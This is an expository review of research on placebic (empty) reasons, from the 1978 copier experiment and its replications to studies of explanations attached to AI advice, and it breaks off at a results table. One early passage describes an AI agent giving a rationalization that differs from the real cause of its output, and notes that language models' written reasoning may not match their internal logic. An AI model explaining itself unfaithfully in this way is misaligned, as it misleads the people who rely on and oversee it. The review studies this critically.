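# Placebic explanations: when a stated reason raises acceptance whether or not the recommendation is right

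## What it means for a reason to raise acceptance regardless of correctness

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds nothing to what its reader already knows. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz introduced the idea in 1978 with an experiment on people using a copying machine. Researchers now apply it to the explanations that accompany AI output, as in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

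Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's shared drive needs a person's approval before it deletes anything. It sends the approver the message "I would like to delete the old files in this folder because they are no longer needed." The clause after "because" has the form of a reason but adds no information, since a proposal to clear out old files already implies that nobody needs them. The reason raises acceptance regardless of correctness if approvers say yes more often with the clause than without it, both for files the company still needs and for files it doesn't.

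Whether that happens is an empirical matter. Settling it takes fairly exact terms, because "people trusted it more" can describe several quite different events.

### Explanations, justifications and empty reasons

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines an explanation as a description that lets the user understand what the agent relied on to reach its result. For the old files, the explanation might be "My rule selects files that nobody has opened for two years." A justification gives reasons to accept the proposal, such as "each file has an identical copy in the archive". An accurate explanation can be a poor justification, because some files, such as tax records, can go unopened for years and still be needed later.

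A rationalization is a justification that a system presents as its explanation although something else produced the output. Perhaps the agent picked these files because the disk was full and they were the largest, and wrote the sentence about archive copies afterwards. That sentence may even be true and a good reason to delete the files, but it is not faithful, because it does not match the reasons that produced the output. This is a practical concern with language models. As *What is an intelligent system?* notes, their written chains of reasoning can be easy to follow and still not match the model's internal logic.

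A placebic reason differs from a weak, false or merely persuasive one. "Nobody has opened these files for a month" is weak because it gives the approver a new fact that bears only slightly on the decision. "Each file has a copy in the archive" is false if the archive is empty. It would settle the matter if it were true, and an approver who looks in the archive will find the error. A merely persuasive reason, such as "in line with best practice, a leaner drive will help your whole team", works through something unrelated to whether the proposal is right, though it may contain new and true information. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), on AI fact-checking of health claims, describes the related property of plausibility. An explanation is plausible when it fits what a given person expects in a given context. Plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially people with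 little prior knowledge.

These labels sort reasons by different criteria (what the reader knows, how much support the reason gives, whether it is true, and how it affects people), so one sentence can fit two of them. For example, an empty reason that raises acceptance is also merely persuasive. Whether a reason is empty also depends on the reader. "The project closed in March" is placebic for the manager who closed it but informative for a colleague who joined in June. An experimenter testing an empty reason therefore has to make sure that participants already know what it conveys.

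### Trust, acceptance and the quality of the decision

Some studies measure the trust people report in a questionnaire, some measure whether they accept recommendations, and some measure how good the final decisions are. A result on one of these measures does not establish the same result on the others.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define trust as an attitude towards a whole system that develops over time. Acceptance is the behaviour of following a recommendation or approving a proposed action. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they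 followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some studies of "reliance" don't measure it through behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. Reasons can also lower trust, as in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), where people trusted a software agent less when given full explanations of its behaviour than when given none.

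Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Many experiments report coarser measures that don't show whether the advice was correct. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight gave the share of decisions in which people agreed with the AI, and eight gave the share in which they switched after seeing its advice.

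In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI system gives ten recommendations on yes-or-no questions, seven right and three wrong, and a person accepts seven of them. If the person accepts the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person instead accepts all three wrong ones and four right ones, and overrides the other three right ones, only four decisions are right. The acceptance rate is 70% in both cases, so a rise in overall acceptance is not by itself evidence of harm or benefit.

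Accuracy alone is not an adequate substitute. In this example, a person who accepts every recommendation scores 70% without judging any of them, so an explanation that only moved a hesitant person towards accepting everything would appear to improve their decisions.

### Two rates, and two numbers made from them

A study needs to count acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations. Let H be the share of right recommendations that people accept, and F the share of wrong ones they accept, which is the rate of overreliance. A reason raises acceptance regardless of correctness when it raises both H and F.

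Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal against noise, turns the pair into a measure of discernment and a measure of readiness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI output for errors (this is Markus Langer, not the Langer of 1978), and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, adopted their approach for advice-taking. The model assumes that every recommendation leaves the person with some impression of its soundness. Right recommendations leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and each spreads out in a bell curve of the same width. The person accepts whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Then:

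d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; about 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would send z to infinity. The usual repair, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also uses, is to add half a case to the count and one to the total.)

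Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the person can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is zero, the threshold is halfway between the curves. When c is negative, the person leans towards accepting recommendations, and when it is positive, towards rejecting them, whatever the quality of the advice.

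In the shared-drive example, using invented numbers, approvers receive 400 deletion requests, 300 for dispensable files and 100 for files that somebody needs. Without a stated reason, they accept 80% of the right requests and 40% of the wrong ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d′ is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. Reason A is the empty clause "because they are no longer needed". Reason B is a link to each file's copy in the archive.

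| | H | F | d′ | c | Requests accepted | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 280 | 300 |
| Reason A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.16 | −0.70 | 325 | 315 |
| Reason B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 300 | 340 |

Both reasons raise acceptance of right requests by the same amount. Reason A lowers the criterion a lot and barely changes sensitivity, so approvers say yes more readily but are about as good as before at telling right requests from wrong ones. Reason B mostly raises sensitivity. A would rank first in a study that counted only acceptances, because it also leads approvers to accept more wrong requests.

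Under reason A, the plain difference between the rates, H − F, falls from 0.40 to 0.35, while d′ rises slightly. They move in opposite directions because the bell-curve model treats a gain from 80% to 90% as a bigger shift than an equal gain near the middle of the scale, so the conclusion that there is "hardly any change" depends partly on that model. An approver who lowers the bar and one to whom every request now looks a little sounder produce the same d′ and c, so telling them apart requires other evidence about how the reason worked.

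Reason A also produced 15 more right decisions than no reason at all, because three in four requests were right. With these rates, the gain disappears if fewer than 60% of requests are right, or, even at 75%, if a wrong deletion does more than twice as much harm as a needless refusal. Accepting more readily is sometimes the correct adjustment, because the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for this.

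### The same measures on real data

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. Adding a written explanation raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference the experiment could not distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The researchers warn against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between the two. Participants in every condition averaged between 62% and 67% correct and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice, so accepting more of it still helped them.

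Other participants saw the overall verdict along with one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by almost exactly as much, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 before and 0.30 after, while c moves from −0.36 to −0.51, so the change is almost entirely in readiness to accept advice.

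Values of c from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different cases. Mishra and colleagues counted every listing, including those where a participant would have agreed with the AI anyway. Berger and colleagues, who reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, counted only cases in which the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. This gives a c of about +0.63, which makes them look stubborn rather than compliant. In the four datasets that included explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in sensitivity or criterion.

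Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for a related reason. Grading each acceptance by its outcome confuses following the AI too often overall with following it on the wrong occasions. They measure the loss from each fault separately, against a rational decision-maker with the same information. When they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, they found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

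These calculations all require a study that includes wrong recommendations and a comparison group that receives no reason. The 1978 experiment had the comparison group, but a request to use a copying machine is not right or wrong in the way a recommendation is, so the experiment could measure only acceptance.

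## The 1978 copy-machine experiment and its replications

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, stationed an experimenter at a library table within sight of a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone placed papers on the machine, the experimenter walked over, just before that person paid, and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. After "Excuse me" and the number of pages came the question "May I use the xerox machine?", which ended in one of three ways:

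- with no reason
- with "because I have to make copies"
- with "because I'm in a rush"

The second wording contains the placebic reason, and the third contains what the researchers called real information. They assigned the wordings at random to 120 people.

A favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. So a 20-page request was a small favour for someone with 30 pages to copy, and a 5-page request was a large one for someone with three. These were the shares of people who agreed, with head counts worked out from the published proportions:

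| | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, Langer and her co-authors compared the plain request with the two wordings that gave a reason, combined, and the difference was statistically significant (p < .05). For large favours, they compared "I'm in a rush" with the other two wordings combined, and the difference was not significant (p between .05 and .10). Neither comparison tests the empty reason alone against no reason.

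A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half the sessions, and a man who knew them ran the rest. People agreed more often when the woman asked. Langer and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the two experimenters, but each of the twelve combinations of wording, favour and experimenter had only about ten of the 120 people, so they could have missed a sizeable difference.

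### Scripts and mindlessness

The experiment tested an idea about attention. Langer and colleagues adapted the concept of a script from the psychologist Robert Abelson. A script is a familiar sequence of events that a person can take part in without working it out afresh. Someone who has granted many small favours may have learned the sequence "favour, reason, comply". The words after "because" fill the slot for a reason, and the person agrees without considering what the words mean. The researchers called such behaviour mindless because the person repeats an old response without processing the new information, even though the behaviour looks thoughtful from outside.

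Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) retells one of Ellen Langer's favourite illustrations. A cashier noticed that Langer's credit card had no signature and asked her to sign it. The cashier then asked her to sign the receipt and compared the two signatures.

If people attend to the information in the request, the empty reason should work no better than no reason, because it adds no information. If they follow a script, as the theory holds, the empty reason should work as well as the real one, and both should beat the plain request. Langer and colleagues also predicted that people would stop following the script and start thinking if agreeing took effort or if the message had an unfamiliar structure. For a large favour, then, the empty reason should again work no better than no reason. All six percentages in the table fit the theory's predictions.

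Two further experiments used the post. In one, physicians returned a pointless questionnaire more often when its cover letter had a familiar form (55% against 32%), but people picked from the telephone directory did not. In the other, secretaries received a memo that said only that it should be returned, and 90% returned it when it resembled their usual memos, against 60% when it did not. These experiments extended the idea of scripts to written messages, but they varied whether a message was signed and whether it was worded as a request or an order, and none of the messages gave a reason.

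Langer and colleagues were more careful about the theory than many people who cite it. They allowed that their participants might have been thinking, but about something other than what the experimenters supposed. They could not rule this out, and left the stronger claim, that participants were not thinking, as a conjecture.

### Courtesy and need

The people at the copier might have been thinking about the person asking. "I have to make copies" gives no new information about why the asker wants the copier, but it may reveal something about the asker. "Have to" suggests an obligation, which is a better ground for a favour than a whim. And someone who offers a reason, even a poor one, acknowledges that going first is an imposition. A fully attentive person could respond to either signal.

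If so, the clause isn't strictly placebic, because it gives the listener information that the plain request did not. The experimenters recorded whether people agreed and counted the copies each person made, but they had no way to check this because they did not ask anyone what they had taken the clause to mean.

Macmillan's textbook section *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests* cites the study for the claim that people tend to comply automatically with a small, polite request. Politeness can't fully explain the results, since all three requests began with "Excuse me", but giving a reason may be a further courtesy.

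For large favours, agreement was 24% both with and without the empty clause, so whatever courtesy or need the clause conveyed had no visible effect. This result fits both the script theory and the possibility that a small courtesy is enough to sway people on a small favour but not a large one. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would need one request that is courteous without giving a reason ("I'm sorry to trouble you") and another that gives a reason but shows neither courtesy nor need. The 1978 experiment included neither, though a critic later tried something close to the second.

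### How much 120 people can establish

The famous jump in agreement from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. Nine of 15 agreed when given no reason, and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty reason. The standard error of the gap is about 14 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 61 points. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the empty reason made no difference.

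The evidence that an empty reason works *as well as* a real one is even weaker. Agreement was 93% among the 15 people given the empty reason and 94% among the 16 given the real one, but with groups this small the true rates could differ by about 17 points in either direction. The real reason also had almost no room to do better, since nearly everyone given the empty one agreed.

Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason falls halfway between the other two. Its 12.5-point advantage over no reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is compatible with no effect.

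Pooling is a fair test of the popular claim that "because" works whatever follows it, but not of the script theory, which predicts no effect for large favours. For that theory to hold, the empty reason must help more with small favours than with large ones, which would appear as an interaction between wording and favour size. The gain was 33 points for small favours and zero for large ones, so the estimated interaction is 33 points, with a standard error of 19 points and a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 70 points. Langer and colleagues reported effects of wording, favour size and experimenter, but no interaction between wording and favour size. Even their overall effect of wording is borderline. They gave it as p < .05, but their reported F(2, 108) = 3.02 corresponds to a p of about .053.

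The researchers used a theory to predict where the effect would appear, planned their comparisons around that prediction, and found the effect there. This makes the result more convincing than a pattern found by searching the data afterwards, but the groups were still small.

The design also has a flaw that more participants would not have fixed. Favour size depended partly on how many pages each person had brought, so the experimenters could not assign it at random. People with long copying jobs were more likely to end up in the small-favour group. They may have differed from people with two pages to copy, such as in how rushed they were, and this could account for some of the difference between the rows of the table.

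### The retellings

The best-known account of the experiment leaves out the large favours. In his book *Magic Words* (2023), the marketing professor Jonah Berger attributed the effect to the word "because" itself, and according to a news headline about the book, using the word more often can increase a person's influence by up to 50%. That figure fits the small favours, for which the empty reason raised agreement by about half, from 60% to 93%, but across all the favours it raised agreement by a third.

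Most people granted the plain request when the favour was small, and three quarters of those given an empty reason refused when the favour was large. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman overstated these results in the *American Economic Review* when he wrote that people rejected the plain request and accepted almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation.

Popular writers have changed other details. The self-help author James Clear describes researchers cutting in front of people waiting in line, but the experimenters did not approach anyone if there was already a line at the machine. A blog post by The Team W mentions the 20-page requests but treats page count as the size of the favour, and concludes that people resist only a little more when the stakes are high. In the experiment, 58% of people refused a large favour even when the asker gave a real reason. Silicon Canals,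 by contrast, gives all the percentages and defines the two sizes of favour correctly.

*Whispering sweet nothings*, a scholarly review of how salespeople undermine the disclosures that come with home loans, also cites the study as a classic demonstration that explanations can gain compliance. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018), a research brief for court staff, applies it to people under supervision in the criminal justice system. The brief acknowledges that the people at the copier may not resemble people under supervision, that the requests were ordinary ones, and that the study does not show how people respond when the asker has authority over them.

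With the large favours included, the study suggests that people can be inattentive to a reason when agreeing is a small inconvenience and start to weigh it when the inconvenience is larger. Persuasion researchers have examined this idea at much greater length. Leaving out the large favours makes it seem that people don't weigh reasons at all.

### What happened when others tried it

Valerie Folkes published the first challenge in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). She argued that people do listen to the reason, and that their response depends on whether the asker could control the circumstance behind it. In her first study, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the asker said "because I don't want to wait" than when the asker said "because I feel really sick". Both clauses have the form of a reason, so people following a script that required only that form would have agreed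 equally often to both.

Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared requests that gave controllable reasons with the requests from 1978. People agreed less often to the requests with controllable reasons, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and their answers suggested that they had thought carefully.

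"I don't want to wait" is close to the missing test of courtesy, because it gives a reason but shows no need and little consideration for the other person. It did badly, which is evidence against the version of the theory in which any words after "because" will work. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people who aren't paying attention can accept an inoffensive empty reason, because rudeness might be what makes them start to listen. Folkes's failures to reproduce the 1978 pattern are about as uncertain as the pattern itself, since they involved only 42 and 96 people spread over several wordings.

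Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that nothing in these results changed their position. They wrote that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, and that the larger task was to specify the conditions for each. This is consistent with what they had reported in 1978, including the results for large favours, but it is much weaker than the claim that made the study famous. Nearly any result is consistent with "sometimes" unless someone says beforehand which requests people will answer mindlessly. The 1978 paper did name two conditions, effort and unfamiliar structure. But "because I don't want to wait" has a familiar structure, so the original theory predicts that it should have worked if the favour was small.

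Later researchers mostly ran conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, put several of these on a common scale, Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

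Two of the studies found modest effects. Ben Slugoski (1995), studying the mindless processing of requests, found a slightly larger effect for requests people perceived as large than for those they perceived as small, the reverse of the 1978 pattern. Pollock, Smith and colleagues (1998) examined reasons while studying the "that's-not-all" technique, in which a seller improves an offer before the customer responds. Their effect for small requests roughly doubles if an additional persuasion group is included.

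The most favourable result came from Key, Edlund and colleagues (2009), who ran the only published direct replication that Heino and colleagues knew of in 2018. The empty reason and the real reason raised agreement by nearly the same amount, as they had for small favours in 1978. But the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants, more than a fifth. That many exclusions could have shifted the result if they fell unevenly across the wordings.

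Key and colleagues also examined which students gave way. *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a summary of their paper, reports that the 129 remaining students were as likely to give way whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition). This is slightly at odds with the theory, since one might expect people who like to think to be less likely to give way without thinking. Students who closely monitored their own social behaviour gave way less often, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to avoid a scene. One suggested explanation is that these students were intent on getting the copies they had been told to make. If so, their situation differed from that of the people in the 1978 experiment, who had come to the library on their own business.

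Heino and colleagues then ran their own test with 280 students at two Finnish vocational schools. The students had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week and to get a text each morning reminding them to put it on. A randomly chosen half got reminders that included a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", and the rest got the reminder alone. Students who got reasons wore the sensor for an average of 4,550 minutes, compared with 4,480 for the others. The researchers could not distinguish this difference from zero, and they ruled out any effect larger than a d of 0.3 in either direction.

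Heino and colleagues distinguish a naive "because-heuristic", in which reasons increase compliance in general, from a weak one, in which they do so only when the favour seems small. Their result counts against the naive version. They say they can't draw conclusions about the weak one, and wearing a sensor from morning to night for a week is not a small favour.

The experiment also differs from the copier study in most other respects. Nobody made a request face to face, and the students had already agreed to take part, so they had no new decision for a reason to influence. Only about three quarters of those who answered a later questionnaire said they had read the messages on at least four mornings. The reasons were also not strictly empty, since it could matter to a student that "the study wouldn't succeed without your help".

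These are the effects on the common scale, mostly as Heino and colleagues calculated them from the published figures:

| Study | Kind of test | Effect of giving a reason (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Langer and colleagues, 1978 | Original experiment | 0.87 for small favours, 0.13 for large |
| Folkes, 1985 | Partial replication with new reasons | −0.03, all reasons pooled |
| Slugoski, 1995 | Conceptual replication | 0.15 for small requests, 0.21 for large |
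| Pollock and colleagues, 1998 | Conceptual replication | 0.22 or 0.43, small requests only |
| Key and colleagues, 2009 | Direct replication | 0.67 for the empty reason, 0.69 for the real one |
| Heino and colleagues, 2018 | Text messages, reasons not strictly empty | Between −0.3 and 0.3 |

Heino and colleagues conclude that there is reason to regard the study of the because-heuristic as a "degenerating research programme", the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research whose supporters keep explaining away failures without making new predictions that succeed. That seems a little harsh, given that the only direct replication they found succeeded. But the only two large effects in the table come from an experiment with about 15 people per wording and from one that lost a fifth of its participants.

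*Mindlessly Polite* provides separate evidence that people sometimes comply without much thought. Participants who went through a sequence of contrasting emotions said less in response to a senseless request and complied with it more. The study doesn't show that hearing a reason causes mindless compliance, because the experimenters varied people's emotions and not the reasons they heard.

These studies make it fairly likely that an empty but inoffensive reason sometimes makes strangers more likely to agree to a small favour, but nobody has measured the effect well. If the true effect is a d of about 0.2, agreement that starts at 60% would rise to about 70%. A study would need about 350 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, far more than any of these studies had. There is no good evidence that an empty reason helps with large favours. An empty explanation attached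 to an algorithm's advice might still have a large effect, but the copier studies give little basis for predicting one.

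## Empty explanations from algorithms

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the copier experiment to a phone app that recommends meals. The app was a mock-up with no underlying algorithm. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

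Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a message that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty about each recommendation.

Afterwards, everyone rated five statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating was 3 for four of the statements and 4 for the other. With empty explanations it was 4 for all five, and with real ones it was 4 for four and 5 for the other. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw empty explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. These groups are even smaller than those at the copier. If the empty explanations made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first two groups would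 occur about 9% of the time, according to an exact test.

### Is "calculated by the algorithm" an empty reason?

The empty message about the meals told people that the recommended one would give them the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". People using a diet app already know that an algorithm chose the meals, so the clause gives them no new information. But it does appeal to the algorithm's authority, which could persuade someone who thinks computers are good at counting calories, and all 30 participants had a background in IT. "Because it is the recommended meal" would have been emptier, since it doesn't appeal to an algorithm.

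The rest of the sentence is a bigger problem because it promises the best result, and the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would cost her much progress. All four people who chose the salad after seeing empty explanations said they wanted the best result for her. Three who refused it said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with the salad. In the group without explanations, all ten people said they avoided the salad because she disliked it. If their version of the app left out the promise along with the explanations, the promise could account for the whole difference in salad choices.

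### Meaningless highlighting

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) provides stronger evidence that meaningless detail can raise acceptance. In the study, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone did no better than chance, while the researchers' classifier was right 87% of the time. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews. Some saw only the classifier's verdict. Others also saw the ten words that weighed most in its calculation, highlighted in darker or lighter blue, and another group saw ten words highlighted at random.

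People followed the verdict 78.7% of the time with the real highlighting and 73.4% with the random highlighting, both significantly more often than with the verdict alone. They followed right verdicts more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, one of which was random highlighting. So random highlighting did not stop people from telling right verdicts from wrong ones, although only about 200 of the 1,600 decisions in each condition involved a wrong verdict.

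An accuracy figure could have a similar effect. When Lai and Tan told people that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, people followed its predictions more often than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10 removed most of the effect. People seem to have responded more to the presence of an accuracy figure than to its value.

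Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that meaningless highlighting had the opposite effect in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They showed 60 students a simulated classifier labelling 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. One group saw red boxes around features such as eyes, ears and paws, another saw boxes around background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy. On both measures, students who had seen meaningless boxes thought the system less accurate than students who had seen none. Meaningful boxes did not raise these estimates above those of the group without boxes.

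The students may have been reasoning well. A classifier that identifies a cat from the trees behind it is likely to fail on new pictures, even if it has done well so far. Nourani and colleagues point out that a box around the background could also accurately show what a model used. Such a box is not a placebic explanation in the strict sense, because it gives the viewer new and unfavourable information about the system.

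The two experiments may disagree because irrelevant explanations were easier to recognize in one than in the other. People can easily see that a patch of grass is no reason to call an animal a dog, but people who can't spot a fake hotel review probably can't tell which of its words are relevant either. The experiments also measured different things. Lai and Tan recorded whether people followed each verdict, while Nourani and colleagues asked how accurate the system seemed.

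Other studies also found that bad explanations do harm. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people answered questions about activities in videos with help from an AI system. They agreed with the system most when it gave accurate explanations, less when it gave none, and least when it gave inaccurate ones. The researchers infer that poor explanations led people to reject some correct answers. In *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust in a classifier, and that meaningful ones did not make people trust a bad classifier. In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) asked 573 people about AI systems that prioritised patients for treatment or predicted reoffending. Explanations the researchers classed as opaque lowered trust and understanding.

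### Reasons attributed to people and to machines

An empty explanation may work differently depending on where people think it comes from. In *In AI We Trust?*, Liu (2021) gave 491 people no explanation, an empty one or a real one from an AI system. The system followed either rules that people had written or rules it had learned from data. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that the empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when people thought they came from a human rather than a machine, but both of Liu's systems were AI. It also describes a similar result from Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased but made no difference for AI moderators.

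If these results are right, they fit the idea that the empty clause at the copier worked as a courtesy, since people may value courtesy more from a person than from software. But the descriptions in *Beyond Satisfaction* need some caution, because it also says that empty explanations strongly improved agreement with an AI classifier in a study by Pias and colleagues, and that study reported no such effect.

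In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 people 60 blurred photographs each. An AI system labelled every photograph, and 12 of the 60 labels were wrong. Some people saw only the label. Others also saw an empty reason, such as "because it looks like a trophy", or a meaningful one, such as "because it has a gold-colored cup and a white square base". Everyone rated how far they agreed with each label.

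The differences the researchers reported depended on who was answering. People high in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions) agreed more with bare labels than with labels that came with either kind of reason. So did people who were less comfortable with technology, as measured by a single question. Among people low in neuroticism, the kind of explanation made no difference.

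The empty reason, "because it looks like a trophy", contains no detail, yet its estimated interaction with neuroticism (−0.15) was about the same as the meaningful reason's (−0.13). For people high in neuroticism, any extra text may have been enough to lower agreement, although the paper's title attributes the effect to detailed explanations.

Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give explanations to people with high neuroticism and low comfort with technology. Their results don't support that advice, because the researchers analysed agreement with right and wrong labels together. If the explanations mainly reduced agreement with the wrong labels, they helped these people.

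### Learning from an empty explanation

Two studies from the University of Tulsa tested whether people learn anything from empty explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the largest total payout. They practised on ten cases, seeing the best age after each answer, and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third also saw empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another third saw informative ones. For the same case, the informative explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

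In the test, people who had received no explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.87 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.52 years for those given informative ones. The informative group was significantly more accurate than the empty group (p = .0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant (p = .073). However, the informative group earned significantly higher bonuses for accurate answers than both other groups.

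The researchers also report that empty explanations and no explanation led to equivalent errors. But they counted any difference smaller than half a year as equivalent, and even informative explanations differed from no explanation by less than that, at 0.35 years.

People were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were empty or informative. Only people who received explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent, but everyone rated their satisfaction with the practice session. People who received empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the session than people who received none (p = .61). With 63 people per group, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so it can't rule out a small increase in satisfaction. People who made smaller errors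 were more satisfied with the practice session, but error size was almost unrelated to satisfaction with the agent.

The same team's chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), gave online workers practice puzzles in which an agent recommended the best move after a mistake. The agent's empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous." An informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which names a tactic the player can use again. The researchers scored each puzzle on speed and number of moves.

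During practice, players who received empty explanations scored higher than players who received none (0.130 against 0.119). In the test, which had no agent, they scored lowest of the three groups, at 0.102, against 0.110 for no explanation and 0.129 for informative explanations. The only significant difference in the test was between empty and informative explanations. The empty explanations may have made players quicker to take the agent's advice, which helped during practice because the advice was always right. The researchers suggest that the explanations gave players confidence in the agent and in themselves.

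These scores are less reliable than they look, because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. Those are all signs of poor performance, and the study was meant to measure performance. The researchers also claim in their abstract to demonstrate that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. But their survey found no significant difference in satisfaction between any of the groups, and the group without explanations appeared, if anything, the most satisfied.

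In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human participants to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. In a placebo test, the researchers supplied explanations written for other cases. These too raised the models' reported confidence but not their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The same two models had also written the explanations. The result may matter to someone who uses one model to check another, but it is weak evidence about people.

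### Results by outcome

Here are the main comparisons involving human participants. "Empty" includes meaningless and inaccurate explanations where a study used those instead.

| Outcome | Study | Empty compared with none | Informative compared with empty |
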